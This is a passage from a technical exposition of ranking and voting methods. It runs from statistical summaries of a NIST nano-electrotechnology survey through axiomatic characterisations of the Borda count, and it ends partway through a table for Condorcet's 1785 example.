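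Measuring closeness by the cosine of the angle between two lists leads to the same order. Kawada proved this in 2018 for positive weights, and Fujishige and Nakada derive it from the least-squares result. The weights must be positive because the totals can otherwise all be zero. With weights of 1, 0 and −1, this happens if three voters rank A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, so every list x fits the ballots equally well.

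The median minimises the sum of absolute distances to the respondents' ranks, and for Sensors it is 3. Replacing 3 with 4 would add one rank of distance for the 254 respondents who put Sensors in their top three and remove one for the other 205, so the sum would rise by 49. Replacing 3 with 2 would remove one rank of distance for the 194 respondents who ranked Sensors first or second and add one for the other 265, so the sum would rise by 71.

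The median depends only on how many respondents fall on each side of it, so extreme ranks have no more influence than moderate ones. Suppose the 26 respondents who ranked Sensors last had ranked it fourth. Its median would still be 3, but its Borda total would rise by 104 points, almost as much as its lead over Fabrication tools. The median's stability is useful if some last places are careless or tactical, but if they express serious objections, a committee may prefer a measure that reflects how far down those respondents ranked the item.

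### Quartiles and the interval around the median

With 459 responses sorted from best rank to worst, the median is the 230th response, the first quartile is at about the 115th and the third is at about the 345th. For Sensors, the cumulative counts show that the 115th response is a rank of 2, the 230th is a 3 and the 345th is a 5. The *interquartile range*, the distance between the first and third quartiles, is therefore 3.

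Software packages calculate quartiles slightly differently. In an example with 184 responses from NIST's appendix to the survey, the first quartile is 2.25 in Minitab and 2.75 in Excel. For the 459 survey responses, both methods give the same whole-number quartiles for every item.

| Technology | Mean rank | Median | Quartiles | Printed interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | 3.56 | 3 | 2 and 5 | ±0.22 |
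| Fabrication tools | 3.80 | 3 | 2 and 6 | ±0.29 |
| Nano-electromechanical systems | 4.30 | 4 | 2 and 6 | ±0.29 |
| Performance assessment | 4.56 | 5 | 3 and 7 | ±0.29 |
| Analytical equipment | 4.63 | 5 | 3 and 6 | ±0.22 |
| Environment, health and safety | 4.87 | 5 | 3 and 7 | ±0.29 |
| Instrumentation | 5.14 | 5 | 4 and 7 | ±0.22 |
| Optical technologies | 5.14 | 5 | 3 and 7 | ±0.29 |

The appendix describes the interval as a 95% confidence interval for the median and gives its half-width as

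1.57 × (third quartile − first quartile) / √n.

For Sensors this is 1.57 × 3 / √459 = 0.22. The formula reproduces all 34 printed intervals from the rank counts.

Bennett and colleagues adapted the formula from an earlier survey on bone-density measurement, which Dienstfrey, Oreskovic and colleagues describe in *Analysis of ISCD-NIST Survey for Bone Health*. The factor of 1.57 dates back to 1978, when McGill, Tukey and Larsen used it in *Variations of Box Plots* to draw notches around the medians in box plots. R Documentation's *Box Plot Statistics* explains that the notches give roughly a 95% interval for the difference between two medians.

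Scherber (2004), in *boxplot notches*, quotes the derivation of the notch length. For normally distributed data, the interquartile range is about 1.35 standard deviations, and the standard error of the median is about 1.25 standard deviations divided by √n. McGill and colleagues extend the notch 1.7 standard errors each way from the median, which equals 1.7 × 1.25 / 1.35, or 1.57, times the interquartile range divided by √n. A 95% interval for a single median would need 1.96 standard errors, which raises the factor from 1.57 to 1.81.

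The notch half-width of 1.7 standard errors is a compromise between two cases. If the two medians are independent and equally precise, their difference has a standard error √2 times that of either one. When their notches just touch, the medians are two half-widths apart, so a half-width of 1.96/√2, or 1.39, standard errors is enough for a test at the 5% level. If one median is much more precise than the other, the half-width has to be close to 1.96 standard errors. The value 1.7 is roughly the average of 1.39 and 1.96.

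Ranking surveys do not fit these assumptions well. The same people rank every item, so the medians are not independent. Ranks are also whole numbers, so with an odd number of respondents the median is always a whole number.

A method based on positions suits such data better. In a random sample of 459, the number of people on one side of the population's median varies roughly like the number of heads in 459 coin tosses, with a standard deviation of 10.7. When the responses are sorted by rank, the 230th is the sample median, and the ranks 21 places on either side of it, at the 209th and 251st responses, form an approximate 95% interval. For Sensors, both ranks are 3. For Fabrication tools the interval runs from 3 to 4, and for Environment, health and safety from 5 to 6. All such intervals understate the uncertainty here, because the respondents were volunteers.

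Bennett and colleagues write that the printed intervals for the items on a list generally do not overlap, and they treat this as evidence that respondents saw differences among the items. But five of the eight technologies have a median of 5 and two have a median of 3, and the intervals of items with the same median overlap completely. No interval on this list extends even a third of a rank from its median, so intervals around different medians never overlap. Comparing the intervals therefore separates the same items as comparing the medians.

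Elsewhere in the paper, Bennett and colleagues caution that the detailed order of items is not very precise. They sort the items into groups by median and use Borda totals only within each group. The first group of technologies contains Sensors and Fabrication tools, the second contains Nano-electromechanical systems, and the third contains the other five.

### Splits and near-ties that the summaries hide

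Three technologies in the table have the same median, quartiles and interval, but very different rank counts. Performance assessment received between 54 and 61 votes at every rank, close to the 57 that random ranking would produce. Environment, health and safety received 71 first places and 96 last places but only 39 fourth places. Optical technologies received 22 first places and 83 last places, with most of its votes in the lower half. The quartiles mark only where the middle half of the responses begins and ends, which is at 3 and 7 for all three technologies.

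Bennett and colleagues saw in the full counts that respondents were split over Environment, health and safety, and looked for the source of the split in another part of the survey. The category ranked first of the eight technologies among the 85 respondents who put medical products first on the products list, but last among the 109 who put computers first. A committee planning standards for medical devices therefore has good reason to disregard the category's sixth place in the combined order.

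On the products list, the median and the total disagree about which of two items should come last. Household and consumer applications has 1,398 points and Transportation 1,396, but Household has the worse median, 7 against 6. The published table also contains a misprint. It gives Transportation 192 seventh places, which would make its row add up to 549 respondents. With 102, the row and the column of seventh places both add up to 459, and the points add up to the printed 1,396. The corrected counts are:

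| Product | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 20 | 12 | 39 | 30 | 47 | 76 | 119 | 116 |
| Transportation | 11 | 23 | 25 | 46 | 61 | 64 | 102 | 127 |

Of the 459 respondents, exactly 230 ranked Transportation sixth or better, just enough for a median of 6. Only 224 ranked Household that high, so its median is 7. If one respondent had moved Transportation from sixth to seventh, its median would also have been 7, which is outside its printed interval of 5.78 to 6.22. The position method gives both products an interval from 6 to 7. Their totals are also close, differing by two points, or 0.004 of a rank per respondent. The survey gives no real basis for putting either product ahead.

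Bennett and colleagues nevertheless assign the two products to separate groups, with Household above Transportation. This order matches the totals, but they say they order groups by median, which would put Transportation first.

### Friedman's test and Kendall's W

Friedman's test uses the mean ranks of all the alternatives to check whether respondents could have been ranking at random. If every order of m alternatives were equally likely, each alternative's expected mean rank would be (m + 1)/2. The test adds up the squared differences from that value:

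Q = 12n / (m(m + 1)) × Σₐ (R̄(a) − (m + 1)/2)²,

where R̄(a) is the mean rank of alternative a. When many people rank at random, Q approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. For eight alternatives its average is then 7, and it exceeds 14.07 only 5% of the time.

The expected mean rank for the eight technologies is 4.5. Sensors, with a mean rank of 3.56, contributes 0.88 to the sum of squared differences, and all eight together contribute 2.384. The multiplier is 12 × 459 / 72 = 76.5, so Q is 182.4, which matches the value in the NIST appendix. Random ranking would produce a value at least this large with a probability below 10⁻³⁵.

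Kendall's W uses the same information to measure agreement on a scale from 0 to 1:

W = Q / (n(m − 1)) = 182.4 / (459 × 7) = 0.057.

If all respondents had given the same order, the mean ranks would have been 1 through 8, and their squared differences from 4.5 would have added up to 42. The actual sum of 2.384 is 5.7% of that.

W also measures how well the totals fit the ballots in the least-squares sense. On every ballot, the squared differences from the average score of 4.5 add up to 42. The mean scores account for 5.7% of this variation, and the rest comes from differences between individual ballots and those means. The average rank correlation between two respondents can be calculated from W as (nW − 1)/(n − 1). Here it is 0.055, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship.

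A result can be overwhelmingly significant even when agreement is very weak, because Q is W multiplied by n(m − 1). With 459 respondents and eight items, any W above about 0.0044 is significant at the 5% level. With ten respondents, W would have to exceed about 0.20. The survey's tiny p-value is therefore due in large part to the number of respondents, and gives little idea of how far they agree.

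Different kinds of disagreement can produce a low W. If half the respondents give one order and the other half give its exact reverse, every mean rank is 4.5 and W is zero. If everyone ranks at random, W is also close to zero. Analysts need the ballots, or at least separate results for subgroups, to distinguish the two cases.

### Testing the difference between two alternatives

Rejecting random ranking does not establish that any particular pair of alternatives differs. The usual follow-up test divides the difference between two mean ranks by its standard error under random ranking:

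z = |R̄(a) − R̄(b)| / √(m(m + 1)/(6n)).

For Sensors and Fabrication tools, z is 0.237/0.162, or about 1.47, below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level in a single comparison. With 28 pairs of technologies, some differences are likely to look significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by dividing the 5% among the comparisons, which raises the threshold for z to about 3.12. Two technologies then have to be about 232 points apart to differ significantly. The widest gap between neighbours in the list, Fabrication tools and Nano-electromechanical systems, is 231 points, so no neighbouring pair meets this standard.

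More basically, the test is defective because its result for two alternatives depends on which others are included, as Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015) show in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* Their examples rank computer algorithms by accuracy on several datasets, so the datasets take the place of voters.

In one example, algorithm A is 50% accurate on ten datasets and 80% accurate on another ten, while B has the same results in reverse. Each wins ten times by the same margin, so a direct comparison finds no difference between them. Benavoli and colleagues then add three more algorithms. On the first ten datasets, B ranks first and A fifth. On the other ten, A ranks third and B fourth. B now wins by four ranks and A by only one, so their mean ranks are 2.5 for B and 4 for A. This difference is significant even after the Bonferroni correction.

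Adding alternatives can also hide a real difference between two of them. In a simulation with 20 datasets, algorithm B was better than A by 1.5 standard deviations on average, and three other algorithms were far better than both. The *sign test*, which counts only how often each of the two beats the other, detected the difference between A and B 94% of the time, compared with 4.6% for the mean-rank test. The three strong algorithms hardly changed the distance between the mean ranks of A and B, but increasing the number of algorithms from two to five made the variance in the mean-rank test's formula five times as large.

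Real results show the same dependence. Benavoli and colleagues compared seven classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, on 54 datasets. They tested one pair alongside each of the ten possible choices of two other classifiers, and the difference between the pair was significant in seven of those tests. They also point out that the formula's standard error assumes random ranking, but analysts use the formula after Friedman's test has already rejected that assumption.

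Benavoli and colleagues recommend the sign test or the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also uses the size of each difference. They can apply the Wilcoxon test to accuracies, which do not change when another algorithm joins the comparison. A ranking survey records only ranks, and the difference between two items' ranks depends on how many other items the respondent puts between them. If the Wilcoxon test were applied to these differences, the other items would affect the result again.

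The sign test avoids the problem but requires the individual ballots. With 459 respondents, about 251 would have to prefer the same item for the result to be significant at the 5% level, before any correction for multiple comparisons.

### Ordering by medians or trimmed scores

Bassett and Persky (1999), in *Robust Voting*, consider ordering the alternatives by median rank instead of mean rank. An alternative that more than half the voters put first has a median rank of 1, and no other alternative can match it. Ordering by median therefore always places a majority's first choice at the top, which the Borda count does not always do.

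A disadvantage of medians is that they often tie. The eight technologies in the survey had only three different medians. Gehrlein and Lepelley (2003), in *On Some Limitations of the Median Voting Rule*, found that the Borda count, plurality and Copeland's rule, which orders alternatives by head-to-head contests, were all more likely than the median rule to produce a decisive result and elected the Condorcet winner more often. Plurality was only slightly easier to manipulate than the median rule and Copeland's rule was harder, even though resistance to tactical voting is the median rule's supposed advantage.

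Trimming offers a compromise between the mean and the median. Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014), in *Voting with Rank Dependent Scoring Rules*, first give points for each rank as usual. They then sort each alternative's n scores from lowest to highest, s₁ to sₙ, and calculate

T = v₁s₁ + v₂s₂ + … + vₙsₙ,

where the multipliers v₁ to vₙ add up to 1 and are the same for every alternative. Equal multipliers give an ordinary scoring rule. Setting the first and last to zero drops each alternative's lowest and highest scores, while putting the whole weight on the middle score gives the median. Judges' scores in Olympic diving and skating work in a similar way, with the extremes left out of the average.

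Goldsmith and colleagues illustrate the effect with four travellers who rank six restaurants. Restaurant a comes first once and third three times, and restaurant c comes second three times and last once. With 5 points for first place down to 0 for last, restaurant a wins the Borda count by 14 points to 12. Dropping each restaurant's highest and lowest scores makes restaurant c the winner, with an average of 4 against 3.

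In an electorate of fixed size, moving an alternative up on a ballot cannot lower its score under any of these rules. But with three or more alternatives and at least five voters, none of the rules always elects the Condorcet winner. Rules that drop a fixed number of scores can also change the winner when every ballot is copied the same number of times. In one example with three voters, b wins after the rule drops each alternative's highest and lowest scores. If three voters cast each of those ballots, the same rule drops only one score in nine at each end instead of one in three, and a wins. Dropping a fixed proportion would keep b as the winner.

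The rules make tactical voting harder in some settings. Goldsmith and colleagues generated 1,000 elections for each of several models of opinion and searched for a false ranking that would benefit one randomly chosen voter. With ten voters, trimming more scores generally gave that voter fewer opportunities to gain from a false ranking, especially when the voters' rankings were similar. The search excluded elections that the voter's favourite had already won, so the results are useful for comparing the rules but not for estimating how often people could manipulate real elections.

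Trimmed scores can be calculated from rank counts alone. Dropping the best 115 and worst 115 ranks for each of the eight technologies leaves the middle 229. Their mean ranks follow the same order as the Borda totals, from 3.23 for Sensors and 3.52 for Fabrication tools to 5.30 for Optical technologies. Instrumentation, which ties with Optical technologies in the Borda totals, is slightly ahead at 5.28. On the products list, however, trimming puts Transportation (6.33) ahead of Household (6.38). Household's two-point lead in the totals therefore depends on ranks outside the middle half, including its 20 first places against Transportation's 11.

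A different approach removes whole ballots. *Statistical Depth Functions for Ranking Distributions* (2022) describes a version of the Borda count that leaves out rankings far from the centre of the group and adds up the scores from the rest. This can protect a survey against corrupted responses, but in an election it would deny some voters any influence because their opinions were unusual.

### Medians of ranks and medians of grades

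*Majority judgment*, a method proposed by Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, also uses medians, but voters grade each candidate on a common scale, such as "excellent" to "bad". The candidate with the highest median grade wins, and a further rule breaks ties. Voters can give several candidates the same grade or reject all of them, whereas a ranking always has a first place, even if the voter considers every candidate poor.

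Grades also differ from ranks when a candidate withdraws. Suppose one voter ranks four candidates B, A, C, D, a second ranks them C, D, B, A, and a third ranks them A, C, D, B. A's ranks are 2, 4 and 1, so its median is 2. B's ranks are 1, 3 and 4, so its median is 3. If C and D withdraw, two of the three voters rank B ahead of A, so B's median becomes 1 while A's stays at 2. Under majority judgment, A and B would keep the same grades after the withdrawal, provided the voters did not adjust their standards to the smaller field.

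Median grades can still go against a large majority. If five voters give option A grades of 9, 9, 5, 4 and 4 out of 10, and give option B 7, 7, 6, 1 and 1, listed in the same voter order, B wins by a median of 6 to 5 even though four of the five voters graded A higher.

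## Theorems that single out the Borda count

Some trimmed rules can change the winner when identical groups of voters combine. Scoring rules cannot, because the combined totals are the sums of the groups' totals. The economist H. Peyton Young built two theorems on that property. His 1975 theorem shows that it leads to scoring rules when a method treats all voters and all alternatives equally. His 1974 theorem adds conditions that only the Borda count meets.

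### From consistency to scoring rules

Young's condition, *consistency*, applies to two separate groups that use the same method. If some alternatives win in both groups, exactly those alternatives must win in the combined electorate. For methods that produce a full order, the condition applies to each pair of alternatives. If one group ranks a above b and the other ranks a above b or ties them, the combined electorate must rank a above b. If both groups tie them, the combined electorate must too.

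Merlin (2003) sets out the other requirements in *The axiomatic characterizations of majority voting and scoring rules*. *Anonymity* means that the result depends only on how many voters cast each ranking. *Neutrality* means that if two alternatives swap names on every ballot, they also swap places in the result. Young proved that any method with these three properties ranks alternatives by point totals, possibly with further sets of weights applied in turn to break remaining ties. John Smith had published a similar result in 1973.

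A fourth condition, *continuity*, removes the tie-breaking weights. Suppose a method counts first places and uses second places only to break ties. If 100 voters rank A, B, C and 99 rank B, C, A, then A wins. A also wins with 1,000 against 999, and with any larger numbers that differ by one, but if the two groups are equal, B wins on second places. Continuity forbids this jump. If A is at least level with B throughout a series of profiles whose proportions approach a limit, A must be at least level with B at the limit.

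The proof is geometric. Young showed that the order of a and b depends only on a list of differences: for each place, the number of voters who put a there minus the number who put b there. By consistency, if a comes out ahead of b in two profiles, it also does so when they are combined. The lists for which a is ahead therefore form a region without dents or holes, as do those for which b is ahead. A flat boundary separates the two regions, and the coefficients in its equation are the weights. Ensuring that the weights fall from first place to last takes a further condition, for example that moving up a ballot never hurts an alternative.

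### Cancellation and its rivals

Young's 1974 theorem keeps neutrality and consistency, drops anonymity, and adds two conditions. *Faithfulness* requires that when there is only one voter, that voter's first choice wins. *Cancellation* requires that when every head-to-head contest is a tie, all the alternatives win together. The Borda count is the only method of choosing winners that meets all four conditions.

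Borda totals count head-to-head votes, so they are all equal when every contest is tied, and the Borda count satisfies cancellation. Four ballots are enough to show that other weights fail when there are four alternatives:

| Voter | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | D | C | A | B |
| 3 | C | B | A | D |
| 4 | D | B | A | C |

All six head-to-head contests are tied, two votes to two. With weights of 1, p, q and 0, the totals are 1 + 3q for A, 3p for B, 1 + p + q for C and 2 for D. These totals are equal only if p is ⅔ and q is ⅓, which makes the weights equally spaced, as in the Borda count. Plurality sets p and q to 0, so D wins outright.

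Cancellation is a stronger assumption than it may seem, because it restricts a consistent method to using only the head-to-head margins. Suppose P and Q are any two profiles whose margins match in every head-to-head contest, and Q′ is Q with every ballot reversed. All contests are tied in P and Q′ together, and also in Q and Q′ together. When all three groups are combined, consistency requires the winners to be those of Q, since P and Q′ cancel out, and also those of P, since Q and Q′ cancel out. P and Q must therefore have the same winners. Someone who thinks that a first place deserves credit of its own has no reason to accept cancellation.

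Other conditions single out plurality instead. Dominique Lepelley proved in 1992 that plurality is the only method that satisfies anonymity, neutrality, consistency and continuity and always elects an alternative that more than half the voters put first. Other scoring rules can fail to elect such an alternative. If slightly more than half the voters rank A first and B second, and the rest rank B first and A last, each has about half the first places. B then wins if second place scores more than last, provided the electorate is large and the majority narrow enough. Merlin also describes a theorem by Jeffrey Richelson that singles out plurality using a condition about removing alternatives. A committee that accepts equal treatment and consistency still has to choose between cancellation and a guarantee for majority favourites, because it cannot have both.

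Farkas and Nitzan showed in 1979 that the Borda winner is also the alternative closest to unanimous support, measured by how many swaps of neighbouring alternatives it would take to move it to the top of every ballot. An alternative in place k on a ballot needs k − 1 swaps, so the Borda winner needs the fewest in total. In the nano-electrotechnology survey, Sensors needs 1,176 swaps and Fabrication tools 1,285. Suzuki, Moretti and Ruellé (2026), who explain this result in *Consistency, unanimity, and the Borda rule in social ranking*, combine the property with a form of consistency and two other conditions to define a Borda method for ranking individuals by the results of the teams they belong to.

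### Condorcet winners and losers

Reading Borda totals as counts of head-to-head votes also gives a short proof of the method's best-known guarantee. With m alternatives scored from m − 1 down to 0, the points on each ballot add up to m(m − 1)/2, so with n voters the average total per alternative is n(m − 1)/2.

A Condorcet loser gets fewer than n/2 votes in each of its m − 1 contests, so its total is below the average of n(m − 1)/2. Some other alternative must score at least the average, so the Condorcet loser cannot win. A Condorcet winner gets more than n/2 votes in each contest, so its total is above the average and it cannot come last.

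The guarantee goes no further. If 51 voters rank A, B, C, D and 49 rank C, B, D, A, then A is the first choice of a majority and beats every opponent by 51 to 49. The Borda totals are 200 for B, 198 for C, 153 for A and 49 for D, so A, the Condorcet winner, finishes third out of four. If every voter reverses their ballot, A becomes the Condorcet loser and finishes second.

Smith stated in 1973 that the Borda count is the only scoring rule under which a Condorcet winner never comes last, and Peter Fishburn and William Gehrlein stated in 1976 that it is the only one that never elects a Condorcet loser. For three alternatives, a construction by Doi and Nakamura shows how a Condorcet loser can win when second place is worth more than half as much as first. Suppose six voters rank B, A, C, six rank C, A, B, and one ranks B, C, A. A loses both contests by 7 to 6. But if first place is worth 1 point,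 second 0.6 and third 0, A's twelve second places earn it 7.2 points, against 7 for B and 6.6 for C. If second place is worth less than half a point, A can win despite losing both contests when half the voters put it first, half put it last, and one extra ballot tips both contests against it. The closer the value of second place is to ½, the more voters such an example needs.

Doi and Nakamura prove that for any scoring rule other than the Borda count, and any second scoring rule, there is a profile in which the first elects a Condorcet loser and the second does not. Only the Borda count, therefore, can make this mistake in a proper subset of the profiles where another rule makes it. Simulations suggest that rules closer to the Borda count elect Condorcet losers less often, but even a closer rule, if it isn't the Borda count, elects one in some profiles where a more distant rule does not.

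An electorate of 37 voters shows how plurality can do better than a rule much closer to the Borda count:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | A | C | B |
| 13 | B | C | A |
| 3 | B | A | C |
| 3 | C | A | B |
| 3 | C | B | A |

A loses to both B and C by 19 to 18. The totals depend on the weight for second place:

| Weight for second place | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
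| 0 (plurality) | 15 | 16 | 6 | B |
| 0.4 | 17.4 | 17.2 | 17.2 | A |
| 0.5 (Borda) | 18 | 17.5 | 20 | C |

When second places have a weight of 0.4, they give A enough points to pass B, whom nearly all voters rank first or last, but they don't give C enough to lead. An organisation that switches from plurality to a mildly top-heavy scale may elect Condorcet losers less often, but it will elect some that plurality would have rejected.

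### Arrow's condition and Maskin's replacement

Young's theorems start from what happens when groups of voters combine, while another line of argument starts from how the result for two alternatives may depend on a third. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, published in 1950 and 1951, concerns methods that turn every possible profile into a group order of three or more alternatives. Arrow required that the group prefer x to y whenever every individual does, that no individual be a dictator whose strict preferences always prevail, and that the group's order of x and y depend only on how individuals order those two, which is called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. No method meets all three requirements, and the Borda count fails only the last.

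Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, argues that Arrow's independence condition is too strong. Its main appeal is that it prevents vote splitting. In his example, based on the 2016 US Republican primaries, 40% of voters rank the candidates Trump, Kasich, Rubio; 25% rank them Rubio, Kasich, Trump; and 35% rank them Kasich, Trump, Rubio. Trump wins under plurality, although 60% prefer Kasich to Trump. If the 25% moved Rubio to the bottom, Kasich would win with 60% of first places. No voter's order of Trump and Kasich would have changed, so Arrow's condition rules out this change of winner.

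But the condition also forbids changes that have nothing to do with splitting first places. Maskin's example has 45% of voters with one ranking and 55% with another. The 55% rank y, x, z throughout, while the 45% move z from between x and y to the bottom. For 100 voters and points of 3, 2 and 1, the Borda totals are:

| Ranking of the 45 | x | y | z | Group order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, z, y | 245 | 210 | 145 | x, y, z |
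| x, y, z | 245 | 255 | 100 | y, x, z |

Nobody has changed their mind about x and y, yet the group's order of the two reverses. Maskin defends the reversal on the grounds that nobody ranks z first in either profile, so z takes no first places from y. He also argues that when the 45% put z between x and y, their ballots suggest they see a larger difference between the two than when they put z below both.

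He makes this suggestion precise by imagining an observer who does not know the voters' utilities. The observer assumes only that the utilities of x, y and z are *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same if the three alternatives swap names. If a voter prefers x to y and the three utilities are r > t > s, the gap between x and y is r − s when z lies between them, r − t when z is below both, and t − s when z is above both. Exchangeability makes the same three numbers equally likely to occur in each order, and r − s is the largest of the three gaps, so the expected gap is larger when z is in between.

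Maskin then relaxes Arrow's condition just enough to allow this inference. His *modified independence* requires the group's order of x and y to stay the same between two profiles if every voter ranks x and y in the same order, with the same number of alternatives between them, in both. He had proposed a similar condition in *A modified version of Arrow's IIA condition* (2020). Plurality still fails because, in the primary example, Rubio is never between Kasich and Trump on the ballots that change, so moving him must not change the order of those two. Runoffs fail for much the same reason.

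A short argument shows that modified independence singles out the Borda count among scoring rules. Suppose one voter ranks x in place k and y in place k + 1, and another voter swaps them. Any scoring rule ties x and y. Now let the first voter move the pair down one place, so that x is in place k + 1 and y in place k + 2. There is still nothing between them, so the tie must remain. The total for x is now 2wₖ₊₁ and the total for y is wₖ + wₖ₊₂, and these are equal only if the steps in weight above and below place k + 1 are equal. The same argument applies at every place, so all the steps are equal, as in the Borda count.

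Maskin's theorem goes further, because it doesn't assume a scoring rule. It assumes a continuum of voters, so a profile gives the proportion of voters with each ranking, not the number. A continuous method that ranks the alternatives for every possible profile must be the Borda count if it satisfies modified independence, anonymity, neutrality, *positive responsiveness* and *ranking consistency*. Positive responsiveness means that if x rises relative to y on some ballots, x cannot fall behind y as a result, and that if a share of voters switch from preferring y to preferring x, a tie becomes a lead for x. Ranking consistency means that if several separate groups each arrive at the same strict order, the alternative at the top of that order also comes top when the groups combine. This is much weaker than Young's consistency, and Maskin knows of no method in practical use that violates it.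 Instant-runoff voting and Copeland's rule satisfy it, for example. Modified independence separates the Borda count from nearly all familiar methods, since they meet the other conditions too.

The Borda count's equal steps between ranks follow from a symmetry argument. Suppose a third of the voters rank x, y, z, a third y, z, x, and a third z, x, y. Renaming x as y, y as z and z as x only exchanges the three groups, so the result cannot change. If x finished ahead of y, the renaming would therefore put y ahead of z, and repeating it would put z ahead of x. These three results contradict each other, and the same argument rules out y finishing ahead of x, so x and y must tie. Two thirds of the voters rank x one place above y, and one third rank y two places above x. One two-place preference therefore offsets two one-place preferences, as it does in the Borda count.

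For any profile of three alternatives, modified independence lets the order of x and y depend on only four numbers: the shares of voters who rank x two places above y, one above, one below and two below. Every profile that gives x and y equal Borda totals is a mixture of four simple profiles like the one above, and symmetry forces a tie in each simple profile. Ranking consistency and continuity extend the tie to the mixtures. Positive responsiveness then puts x ahead whenever its Borda total is higher than y's.

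### Testing the inference from ranks to intensity

Exchangeability may fail when someone can choose what goes on the list. Suppose that each voter's utilities for x and y are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and that the sponsor of x adds z, a copy of x that everyone likes slightly less. Everyone who prefers y to x then ranks y, x, z, and everyone who prefers x ranks x, z, y, except for a few who barely prefer it. The average utility gap between x and y is ⅓ in both groups, but each x, z, y ballot puts x two points ahead of y, while each y, x, z ballot puts y only one point ahead of x. If 45 out of 100 voters prefer x, the ballots are those in the first row of Maskin's example, and x wins even though the other 55 prefer y just as strongly on average.

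Maskin replies to worries about asymmetry that a society may choose its method long before it knows the alternatives. Any of the three could then turn out to be the copy, and averaging over the possibilities restores exchangeability. If x, y and z are equally likely to play each part in the example, the average gap between x and y is ⅓ when z lies between them and ⅙ when it does not. The ⅙ comes from including cases in which x and y are near-copies and the gap is almost zero. So the inference holds on average over many possible lists, but it is mistaken for the list in the example, and the mistake benefits the person who added z. The reply is more convincing for a constitution than for a survey whose organisers write the items after settling on the points. The nano-electrotechnology committee reduced this risk by cutting the overlap among its items.

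Modified independence does not prevent this either. Maskin treats a candidate who does not run as one whom every voter ranks last, and defines a spoiler as a candidate who changes the order of two others by moving from the bottom of some ballots to the top. In his 45% example, z makes y lose the election but does not count as a spoiler, because z moves from the bottom only to the middle.

The inference also implies only that the expected gap between x and y is larger when z lies between them, not that it is twice as large. To tell whether the gap is larger when z is above both or below both, the observer would need to know more about the distribution of utilities. An analyst who knows more may have a reason to reject modified independence, which requires a one-place gap to count the same wherever it occurs. With exponential utilities, for example, the best weights are top-heavy.

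Nitzan and Nitzan object in *Balancing Democracy* that scoring rules impose utilities of an arbitrary form, which depend only on rank and are the same for everyone. Maskin agrees that the Borda count compares preferences across voters, since one voter who ranks A two places above B cancels out two voters who each rank B one place above A. He replies that none of his axioms mentions such comparisons and that they follow from the axioms jointly. He also doubts that asking voters for their utilities would work better, because nobody can check the answers and voters would have an incentive to exaggerate even with two alternatives.

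Nitzan and Nitzan also compare what is lost under the Borda count and under majority rule when the two disagree about a pair. The loss under the Borda count is the majority's lead in votes as a share of the majority. The loss under majority rule is the Borda winner's lead in points as a share of its total. On average, they find a smaller loss under majority rule. But that loss depends on how many points last place receives. In Maskin's first profile, where x leads on points and y has the majority, the loss under the Borda count is (55 − 45)/55, or 18%. Majority rule does worse with the points Nitzan and Nitzan use, 2, 1 and 0, where its loss is (145 − 110)/145, or 24%. It does better with 3, 2 and 1, where its loss is (245 − 210)/245, or 14%. Both scales always give the same order, so a comparison that depends on which one is used is weak evidence against the Borda count.

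### How many of the axioms are necessary

Gabriel Gendler, a mathematician, found that the answer depends on the number of alternatives. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs methods for three candidates that satisfy modified independence, anonymity, neutrality, positive responsiveness and Arrow's unanimity requirement but are not the Borda count. Maskin quotes one of them to show that his theorem needs ranking consistency. Let p₂ and p₁ be the shares of voters who rank x two places and one place above y, and let q₂ and q₁ be the shares who rank y two places and one place above x. The method puts x above y if

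(6 + p₂ + q₁)(2p₂ − q₁) + (6 + p₁ + q₂)(p₁ − 2q₂) > 0.

If the first bracket in each product were the same constant, Gendler's method would be the Borda count. Because the brackets vary slightly with the ballots, the two methods can disagree when totals are close. Suppose five voters rank y, z, x, three rank x, z, y, two rank x, y, z and two rank z, x, y. Each candidate has 12 Borda points, but Gendler's method produces the order y, z, x. A small enough shift of support towards x would give x a higher Borda total than y but still leave it behind y under Gendler's method. The formula has no obvious appeal as a way to run an election, but it satisfies every condition in Maskin's list except ranking consistency. Modified independence and equal treatment alone therefore do not force equal steps when there are only three candidates.

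These exceptions disappear with four or more candidates. In *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda*, Gendler (2024) proves that if a method for a finite electorate accepts all profiles and satisfies modified independence, anonymity and neutrality, it must be the Borda count, its reverse, or a rule that always ties all candidates. Requiring the group to follow a unanimous preference leaves only the Borda count. The same conditions, including unanimity, also single out the Borda count for an infinite electorate, so neither continuity nor ranking consistency is necessary.

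The proof derives new ties from known ones. If, for every k, as many voters rank x exactly k places above y as rank y exactly k places above x, then x and y must tie by symmetry. If x ties with y and y ties with z, then x must also tie with z. A voter's gap between x and z is the sum of the gaps from x to y and from y to z, so linking two ties in this way gives a tie for a new combination of gaps. With four places on the ballot, there are enough ways to split the gaps to prove a tie in every profile where two candidates have equal Borda totals.

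For three candidates, Gendler's exceptions also exist in finite electorates with enough voters, so a finite version of Maskin's theorem still needs a further condition. Continuity has no direct meaning when voters come in whole numbers. In its place, Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, use an axiom that a small change in voters' preferences should not change the group's order too much, and they extend the theorem to finitely many voters.

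## Failures that no choice of weights removes

In the earlier example with 100 voters, the Borda count put the Condorcet winner third out of four. Plurality would have elected that candidate from the same ballots, so a committee might hope to avoid the problem by choosing different weights. In 1785 Condorcet published an example in which no reasonable weights help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives the ballots of its 81 voters:

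| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | A | B | C |
| 1 | A | C | B |
| 29 | B | A | C |
| 10 | B | C | A |
| 10 | C | A | B |
| 1 | C | B | A |

A beats B by 41 votes to 40 and C by 60 to 21, so A is the Condorcet winner. But the rank counts favour B:

| | First | Second | Third | Borda total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
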